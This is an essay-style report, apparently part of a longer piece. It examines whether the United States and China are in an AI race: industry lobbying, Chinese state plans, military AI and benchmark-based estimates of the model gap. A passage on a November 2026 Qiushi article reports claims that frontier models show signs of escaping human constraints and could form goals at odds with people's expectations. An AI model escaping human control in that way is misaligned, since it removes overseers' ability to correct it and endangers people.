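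Leading the Future did not always talk about China or AI. In one advertisement, the network attacked Bores over work that Palantir, his former employer, had done for the immigration authorities, presumably because Democratic voters in Manhattan cared more about immigration raids than about Chinese AI.

Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First, which had campaigned for that outcome, called it "a crushing blow", but the election went badly for Republicans generally. Anthropic had given Public First $20 million in February 2026, and OpenAI's president was financing the other side of the argument over regulation, although both companies warn about China.

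### Who spread the idea

In "When the Chips are Down" (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace the industry's use of the race argument through sources such as advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and match it with the policies that companies were seeking. They also compare the argument with China's own policies and find that it fits them poorly. Liu, who based her article in Transformer largely on the study, writes that the industry has used the argument to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

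Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces an earlier version, in which he wrote that the story began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one.

The historical method is good at showing what companies wanted when they mentioned China, but less good at showing what the mention achieved. The study was a search for people who used the argument, so it cannot show how often companies made the same requests without it, or whether officials would have agreed anyway. The term "US-associated actors" covers officials and think tanks as well as companies.

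Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. They looked for the "competition frame", their term for any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The researchers sorted each use by whether the writer or speaker was explaining the state of the world, urging people to change it, or criticising the frame itself.

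The number of articles describing AI development as a race grew over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's 2017 AI plan. Most uses of the race frame were explanations rather than calls to action. In the United States, the calls to action came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department, and abroad from the French and Russian governments.

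These results support part of the company-led account, since technology companies were among the main groups that used the frame to make demands. But senators and defence officials did so too. The study is also limited evidence here because it counted rivalry between companies as well as between countries, which may help explain the early peak. It covered three outlets, none of them Chinese, and ended three years before ChatGPT.

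Two other works differ on where the framing began. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, traces the "cold war" framing largely to state actors and pundits. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses first linked unfettered AI development to American values, and a number of senators then took up the link. That order partly reflects the format of hearings, in which witnesses make their statements before senators question them. Probably neither group simply got the idea from the other, since security officials were already worried about China and companies had requests they could tie to that worry.

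### How officials took it up

The Biden administration's concern had sources outside the companies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry in Washington about the misuse of AI became a focus on China during 2021 and 2022, and then led to the export controls of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Wired traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, among them Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission.

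After ChatGPT's release, some of Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 Axios report on their background conversations. The advisers mentioned ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but Axios described them as "unusually blunt in private" and reported that they calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. In his farewell address that month, Biden said that America, "not China", must lead the world in AI, and he also asked for safeguards.

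On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones at much lower cost. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, said that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own.

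In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. The company had trained its R1 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia built to stay within American export limits. American officials took R1's success as proof that the controls leaked, and so as a reason to add more. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. The cycle is real, but it would also occur between countries that really were racing, so its existence does not show whether those claims are true.

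In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Its first line describes AI as a race for "global dominance". The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon. It also promotes exports of the whole American technology stack. Phenomenal World (2025) links this shift towards exports to American technology executives, who had earned as much as they could from hardware controls and were looking abroad for growth.

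On four of OpenAI's five subjects, the plan roughly matched what the company had asked for. It left out the fifth, copyright, although Trump said at the launch that nobody could expect AI companies to pay for every article they learn from. Many of the officials already shared the industry's outlook, which makes the overlap weaker evidence that lobbying shaped the plan. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office that collected the proposals, had held a senior post at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, has advised Karp. It is hard to tell which of these officials' views came from lobbyists in 2025 and which they had held for years.

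Donations do not explain everything either. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman and Karp each gave the same amount personally. Three months after the inauguration, the government stopped Nvidia from selling its main product for the Chinese market without a licence.

### Nvidia, Anthropic and the sale of chips

That product was the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under the export controls. The licensing requirement forced the company to write off billions of dollars of inventory, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes. By the summer the administration planned instead to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip,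 to approved Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

Nvidia argues for such sales in the language of a contest, saying that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Jensen Huang, who led the company until Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November 2026, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. Within hours he softened this, saying that China was nanoseconds behind and that America should win by racing ahead and attracting developers everywhere. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told an Axios event in September 2025 that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but that spreading American technology around the world was good.

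Dario Amodei said at the same event that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". His company, Anthropic, set out the full case in *2028* (2026). Anthropic argues that compute is the most important ingredient of frontier AI and that Chinese laboratories have too little of it. It says they keep up by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method known as distillation. If Washington closes these routes, Anthropic argues, democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage.

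Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, and China is one of the largest markets it could have. Anthropic sells no chips but needs enormous numbers of them. Tighter controls may leave more chips for American buyers, and they hold back the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's product directly. So a company can say that America must beat China and still back whichever chip policy helps its business.

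### Interest, belief and salesmanship

The simplest explanation for the talk of a race is money. If it is right, companies should invoke China when it helps them financially and change what they say when their interests change. Zuckerberg did roughly that between his jog in Beijing and his testimony in Washington. Nvidia and Anthropic also fit the pattern, as does OpenAI's list, since every item on it would have helped OpenAI. The AI Now Institute describes a wider version of this pattern, in which companies first used the arms-race argument against bills on privacy, competition and AI accountability, and later used it to seek subsidies and public investment.

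But some of the people involved believed in a race before they had anything to sell. In 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, three researchers at Oxford circulated a mathematical model of teams racing to build powerful AI and neglecting safety. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Neither the researchers nor Altman was lobbying anyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his case for beating China in 2024 and started his investment fund shortly afterwards. He seems to have invested according to what he believed, though he may already have been planning the fund when he wrote.

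Anthropic has also acted on its stated view at some cost. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a few per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. In November Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He risked offending a major investor by saying so, which suggests he meant it. The ban probably also served Anthropic's interests by making distillation harder and winning goodwill in Washington, but the company could have won much of that goodwill through speeches alone.

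AI companies seem to name China as the rival so often partly because it persuades their audience. Money and belief don't fully explain the choice. In Altman's 2015 email, the rival was Google. When he spoke to intelligence officials two years later, it was a Chinese Manhattan Project. He may have learned something alarming about China in between, but he was also addressing people whose job is to worry about foreign powers and who had no reason to fund a victory over Google. "There's an open secret in DC," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Zuckerberg's notes fit this explanation, as does the immigration advertisement, in which the same kind of campaigners chose a different subject for a different audience.

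The three explanations more often complement each other than conflict. Many founders sincerely think that AI will be enormously powerful and that it matters who builds it. Their companies also want specific things from government, such as cheaper data or fewer state laws, and because they know what persuades Washington, they present these requests as ways to beat China. The importance of each explanation varies by company. The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Anthropic, which has given up sales. OpenAI tied all five of its requests to China, which looks mostly like salesmanship. Nvidia's position on chip exports matches its sales interests so closely that its public statements reveal little about what its executives believe.

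None of this makes the claim false. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) argued for a faster expansion of the electricity supply, which its own data centres badly needed, by pointing out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time, but most of the American ones were solar panels and batteries, so the gap is real.

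A speaker's interests matter most when listeners cannot check his claim. The officials Altman spoke to could not see the evidence for a Chinese AGI project, so his need for funding was a good reason to doubt him. A speaker's interests matter less for claims about power stations, which anyone can check. It also makes sense to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as Amodei's attacks on exports by one of his company's investors.

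### The interests of the critics

The people who call the race a fiction deserve the same scrutiny. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that focuses on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Yi-Ling Liu was a resident journalist when she wrote her article. A funder that worries about dangerous AI has reason to welcome work that discredits a leading argument against regulating it. Hashim, one of Liu's co-authors, edits Transformer, so the publication was presenting its own editor's research.

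The foundation has also funded people who promoted the idea of a race. It funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, which Transformer lists among the institutions that seem to have shaped Biden's policy of containing China. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Because the foundation has supported both people who promoted the idea and people who reject it, its funding is a poor guide to what any of them will conclude. The quotations in Transformer's article are also easier to check than the motives of the people who collected them.

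Critics can have institutional reasons for doubt too. The AI Now Institute campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the argument that those companies are national assets makes that campaign harder. Chatham House is a British institute, and readers in Britain have little to gain if two foreign powers own the technology. Even so, Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) sensibly advises them to take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously, but not to accept it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

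China's government has an obvious interest in persuading Americans to slow down. Rosen (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, cites a report in which OpenAI found that users in China had used its models in apparently covert campaigns to influence the American debate about AI. OpenAI needs data centres, so it gains if people associate opposition to them with Beijing, but only OpenAI had access to the accounts. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project had already accused politicians who call for more regulation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. An objection to a data centre may still be right if China covertly supports it, as Nvidia's view of chip exports may be right despite its profits.

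## Whether China is pursuing the same goal

Americans who say that China is racing may mean that China wants to lead the world in AI, that its government is trying to build AGI or superintelligence first, or that its companies are. People often conflate these claims. China's government has said openly since 2017 that it wants to lead. Several Chinese companies have said they aim to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has also named superintelligence as a goal. But there is little public evidence that the government itself is trying to build either one before the United States does. Only such a government effort would match the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman described to intelligence officials.

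### What the state's plans commit it to

In its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, said Chinese AI should keep pace with the world's best by 2020 and lead in some areas by 2025. By 2030, it said, China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The plan covers factories, farms, hospitals and courts, and has a section on joining civilian and military research. It lists general AI among many topics for basic research, with no deadline or budget of its own.

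Altman was right that China had set a date for leading the world in AI, but China could meet that target with excellent factory robots and medical software, without building AGI. The plan barely mentions AGI, though this is only weak evidence of what Beijing wants now, because officials wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, when hardly any government was thinking about AGI.

The AI+ Initiative is better evidence of China's goals. The State Council launched it in August 2025, well after American executives had begun predicting AGI within a few years. Its main targets are for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer calls it China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The initiative follows the model of Internet+, a 2015 programme to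 get businesses online, and its most urgent aims are to lift the economy and cope with an ageing population.

In their Wire China essay *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke point out that Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched leading Western ones. A government that wanted to reach AGI first would then have had good reason to fund those two companies. Instead, the Chinese government put more effort into getting other industries to use AI.

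The government's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads the cautious wording as a sign that the government has not settled on an approach. The promise still goes slightly beyond AI+, since it gives research on general AI a place in the country's main planning document. But Chinese planners usually attach numbers and dates to their top priorities, and this promise has neither. In a June 2026 article for the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, the scholar Yang Jianlei quotes another passage of the plan, about deepening AI+ and transforming production by using China's data, its complete range of industries and its many settings for applying AI.

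Published plans are good evidence of what the leadership wants from ministries and provinces, because officials' careers depend partly on carrying out the plans. The government would leave secret programmes out of these documents, so they are poor evidence about such programmes.

### The Chinese term for AGI

The Chinese phrase usually translated as AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general-purpose or in common use. According to Transformer, "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a more direct translation, and the phrase suggests a technology with many uses more than it suggests a machine that rivals people. A chatbot that can translate, write code and answer medical questions is general-purpose in this sense, even if it falls well short of AGI.

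The difference affects how to read one of the strongest pieces of evidence for official interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leading body, said after a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI, foster innovation and guard against the risks. The Politburo may well have meant systems like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier, though in English the statement looks like an endorsement of AGI. A month later the city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong* AI, covering computing power, training data and uses in medicine, finance and city government.

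The ambiguity doesn't settle whether China is pursuing the same goal, because Chinese scientists and executives use the same phrase when they mean AGI in OpenAI's sense. Superintelligence is easier to track, since Chinese has separate terms for it. In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, printed a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why the world is paying attention to "super AI". Peng distinguished it from general AI, which he said people were enthusiastic about. Chinese planners therefore have the words to make superintelligence a national goal, but they chose not to do so in AI+.

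### Xi Jinping's statements and the Party press

Xi has treated AI mainly as a technology that China should master and use. In October 2018 he told the Politburo that China had to be at the forefront of AI theory and take a commanding position in its core technologies. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China still had gaps to close, and he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software and a strong focus on applications. Three months later, at a conference on cities, he asked whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was complaining about duplication, so he may have wanted to concentrate the effort, but the remark does not sound as if he thought China had to hurry.

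In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, the questions he asked there included how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think, and how to ensure safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He called for openness and innovation, safe and controllable AI, exchange between civilisations and better global governance. Such speeches are partly diplomacy, and a government that hoped to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to tell foreign guests so.

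Articles in *Qiushi* are more revealing because Party officials read them for guidance. On 16 November 2026 the journal published an article on the challenges of governing AI globally under the name Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing did not propose slowing AI development. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

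The article is evidence against the idea that Chinese officials regard an intelligence explosion as science fiction, but it doesn't show whether China is racing to cause one. An official who believes in an intelligence explosion might want to prevent it, or might want China to have the first one. Qing argued for international cooperation and criticised countries that impose export controls, but Beijing would probably want to publish both points in either case.

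China's most direct official statement about "super intelligence" that autumn concerned the term itself. In its summary of the results of Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the American side used the term in place of "artificial intelligence", as the Trump administration now does for AI of every kind. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), but this did not commit China to anything. Twelve days earlier, another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had responded to American executives' calls to slow AI down by criticising "narratives about threats", so Beijing was not offering to slow down either.

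### The argument that China is in a different contest

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge gives the fullest argument against the claim that China is racing the United States to an AI lead that could be kept indefinitely. He accepts, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, that AI could plausibly make such a lead possible. Someone who expects AGI to be decisive can therefore agree with him about China.

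Part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is what Chinese experts think. He and Loke wrote in 2025 that most of the government's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw the current kind of AI as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. The two also found it unclear whether China's top leaders wanted AGI, as Americans define it, at all. This evidence may be out of date, because AI improved a great deal in the following year and Qing's article suggests that at least some people close to the leadership have changed their minds.

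He and Loke also found no sign of a large state investment resembling the Manhattan Project. The best-known official proposal for one came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues note, it recommended a programme on that model "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that AI development lacks the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. China's government has encouraged its companies to publish open-weight models, which American rivals can examine freely. This suggests that it does not expect the first AGI to decide who rules the world.

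Sheehan told Transformer that China focuses on use because the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its "economic, political and social goals, five years from now". China's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in People's Daily. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. The Party's concern for control gives it some reason to be wary of machines smarter than its officials, though it might also hope that such machines would help it keep control.

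China is still ambitious about AI. Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing in other areas, which are efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI with physical machines. Competing on efficiency means trying to get the same performance from fewer chips, and competing on adoption means trying to get a model into the most phones, offices and foreign countries. China already has a large advantage in physical integration, since its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. Chan attributes this pattern both to limits on what the industry can do and to what Beijing wants.

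Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, gives a Chinese version of the same idea in *China's AI Strategy* (2025). He contrasts speculative attempts at AGI with a pragmatic "AI plus" path of specialised systems that soon pay for themselves. He argues that China's open models draw in developers abroad, especially in poorer countries, much as Mao's forces took the countryside before the cities. Di still wants China to dominate, but by getting other people to use its technology. David Sacks means something similar when he says he wants the world to run on the American technology stack. On this reading, the two governments share the goal of market leadership rather than AGI.

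*America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. The comparison fits the two governments' stated policies but fits the companies less well.

How the state uses computing power is the most concrete test of whether China is racing to build AGI. To train a frontier model, a developer needs tens of thousands of advanced chips working together. China has too few of these chips, and they are spread among many technology companies, telecoms operators and local governments. In early 2025 Chinese media reported that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was idle. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have obvious reasons to gather the best chips in a few places and give them to its best team. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and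 four co-authors published in April 2025, China does this in mid-2026. The publication Transformer found in 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to centralise compute.

This is stronger evidence than speeches, because satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment that a very large data centre needs. But it is evidence only against a state programme that follows the American method of training ever larger models with ever more chips. Several prominent Chinese scientists think this method will not lead to AGI.

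### The companies that say they want AGI

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal since 2023. The way he ran the company suggests he means it. He funded the company with profits from his hedge fund, published its research and for a long time showed little interest in selling anything.

Alibaba is much larger and runs the same kind of cloud business as Amazon. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was now the company's primary objective, and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That September, Wu told the company's annual conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba beside Meta among the established companies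 that aim for superintelligence.

Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, also says it wants AGI. According to jacquesthibs, the company hopes to make its next model "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Both ideas are uncomfortably close to the process that is supposed to set off an intelligence explosion. The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies are now convinced about AGI but not yet about superintelligence. Wu is an exception, at least in what he says.

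Executives have reasons to talk like this whether or not they believe it. Talk of AGI attracts investors and ambitious young researchers in Hangzhou as in San Francisco, and Alibaba can rent out its new data centres even if AGI never comes. Spending is harder to fake than talk. Transformer notes that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Alibaba's $53 billion is a large sum for any company.

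Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argues that true AGI needs a body so that it can act in the physical world. So does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory carries humanity into a new era, and that he rarely sees this view in Chinese discussion. A company can work hard on AGI without believing that the first to build it wins everything.

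The first premise of the race claim is therefore true of some leading Chinese companies. Whether it is also true of China depends on how far the state could use what they build, and the Party has more power to do so than the White House. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin and soon after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. If DeepSeek or Alibaba built AGI, Beijing could probably take control of it within days, so the government could benefit from a race to AGI without organising one.

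### State money, the armed forces and other routes to AGI

China's government also spends heavily on the things an AGI programme would need. In May 2024 it set up the third stage of its main semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In January 2025 that fund helped to start another, worth 60 billion yuan, for AI companies. Two months later investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought stakes in Zhipu. City governments often buy into companies to attract jobs and tax revenue, so these purchases are weak evidence of their views on AGI. The semiconductor funds are weak evidence too, since China would want its own chips for phones, cars and missiles regardless of AGI. Still, if China succeeds in making advanced chips, it could turn to AGI much more quickly.

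Beijing has also begun to treat AI researchers and companies as strategic assets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. China later blocked Meta's purchase, for about $2 billion, of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* lists this as an "own goal". These steps show that the government does not want to lose its AI industry to America, but it might feel the same way about its battery makers.

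China also wants AI for war, so people who call its aims purely economic are mistaken. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to run weapons and command systems, as the coming form of war. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2020. It estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts covered uses including autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, equipment maintenance and target recognition. None of these uses requires AGI, and neither do Russia's attack drones.

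The most direct challenge to Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, who have spent years collecting Chinese papers and policy documents on general AI. In two studies published with colleagues in January 2025, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* and *Wuhan's AI Development*, they argue that the Chinese state does want AGI but is backing several routes to it. Some of the researchers it funds take ideas from the brain. Others put AI into robots and city systems, using Wuhan as a testing ground, so that it can learn from the physical world. In 2024, Zhu's institute, which the Beijing city government supports, introduced Tong Tong, a virtual little girl that learns by setting itself tasks in a simulated home.

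If Hannas and Chang are right, the lack of a giant state data centre is much less reassuring, because some of these approaches need fewer chips. Analysts who look only for an American type of programme could miss a Chinese one. Hannas and Chang's studies show that parts of the Chinese state pay for research on AGI and that scientists with good political connections take it seriously. The studies are weaker evidence that China is racing to build AGI first. States pay for much long-range research, including on nuclear fusion, without thinking that the first to succeed will dominate the others. No deadline for building AGI, or order to beat the Americans to it, has come to light in the published record.

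### A shortage of chips or a difference of aims

Chinese AI companies spend little compared with American ones, but many of them would like to spend more and cannot get the chips. People who think China is not racing often cite this low spending, which would support their case only if the companies could spend more and chose not to.

Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Yang admits in *Hongqi Wengao* that foreigners still control the supply of high-end chips for training. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, it had to stop taking new paying customers. Cognitive Revolution attributes the halt to the shortage of chips, so it isn't evidence that Moonshot has modest aims.

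The chip shortage explains less about the government's behavior. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The chip was far from Nvidia's best, but several companies had begun testing it and indicated that they would order tens of thousands. The government apparently preferred to give Chinese chipmakers customers, even if its AI companies had less computing power for the time being. That choice makes sense for a government that expects a long competition and fears depending on the United States, but little sense for one that expects AGI within two or three years and thinks the first to build it will dominate.

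Over time, a shortage can also change what people aim for. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Wide adoption suits China's strong industry, plentiful specialised data and many competent engineers. Yang hopes that foreign restrictions will free China from dependence on the Western "brute-force" approach of piling up computing power and electricity, and help it go from following to leading.

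If Ng is right, China's current strategy is partly an adaptation to export controls, and its aims could change if the chip shortage eased. The shortage may already be easing a little, since Meituan, a food-delivery company, has trained a model called LongCat on Chinese chips. With plenty of chips, Chinese companies would almost certainly spend more on frontier models, but it is much less certain that the government would then want to reach AGI first.

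### Secret and late entry

A secret Chinese AGI programme is hard to rule out, because China has run a secret weapons programme before. Its leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, and the scientists who worked on it disappeared from public life for years. An AGI programme that relied on scaling would be harder to hide, because it would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips and hundreds of researchers who now publish papers and change jobs. A smaller programme to test new ideas, or to study stolen American models, would be much easier to hide. Intelligence agencies may know more about this than the public does, but no public evidence has yet confirmed Altman's 2017 claim.

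The more serious possibility is that China joins the race late. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI it has a clear path to being competitive", unless American laboratories become much better at protecting their secrets. He does not claim that the Party is already racing. China has companies that can train very good models, plentiful electricity and a political system that can move people and money quickly. It would still lack chips, a shortage the government could not end just by ordering it.

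Much of the evidence that China is not racing concerns what its leaders have wanted so far, which could change faster than the country's capacity to make chips. The *Qiushi* article could be an early sign that they are deciding to race, or that they are deciding to treat superintelligence as a danger to all countries. An order to move the best chips from many companies to a few sites would be much clearer evidence of a decision to race. So would a sudden end to open-weight releases by the strongest Chinese laboratories, although a company may also stop releasing open-weight models because it wants to charge for them.

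## How far ahead the United States is

The race claim's second premise is that the United States and China are close enough for speed to decide the outcome if Beijing did decide to race for AGI. They are that close in models. The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly three to eight months for most of 2026. The American lead is much larger in the chips that train and run the models, and it has been growing.

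### Scores, months and resources

The simplest measure compares two models' scores on the same test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such a figure depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On school competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but the problems were too easy to show how far apart the models were. On abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

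A lead measured in months is easier to interpret than one measured in percentages, but there are two ways to count the months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to reach today's American level. Most published figures measure the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

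Neither gap takes account of resources. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country is stronger. A country can also have the best model but use AI less than its rival.

### Turning a score into months

CAISI's test of V4 Pro shows how the conversion works. Its statisticians borrowed a method from school examinations, called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

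p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

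CAISI converted the gap into months by finding when American models were at V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which came out eight months before V4 Pro. American models gained about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so the margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, shifts the estimate by only about half a month.

The choice of tests matters much more. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's figure is more believable, although CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found the same pattern, with open-weight models trailing closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests but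 only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions may accidentally end up in its training data.

### The gap between models in 2026

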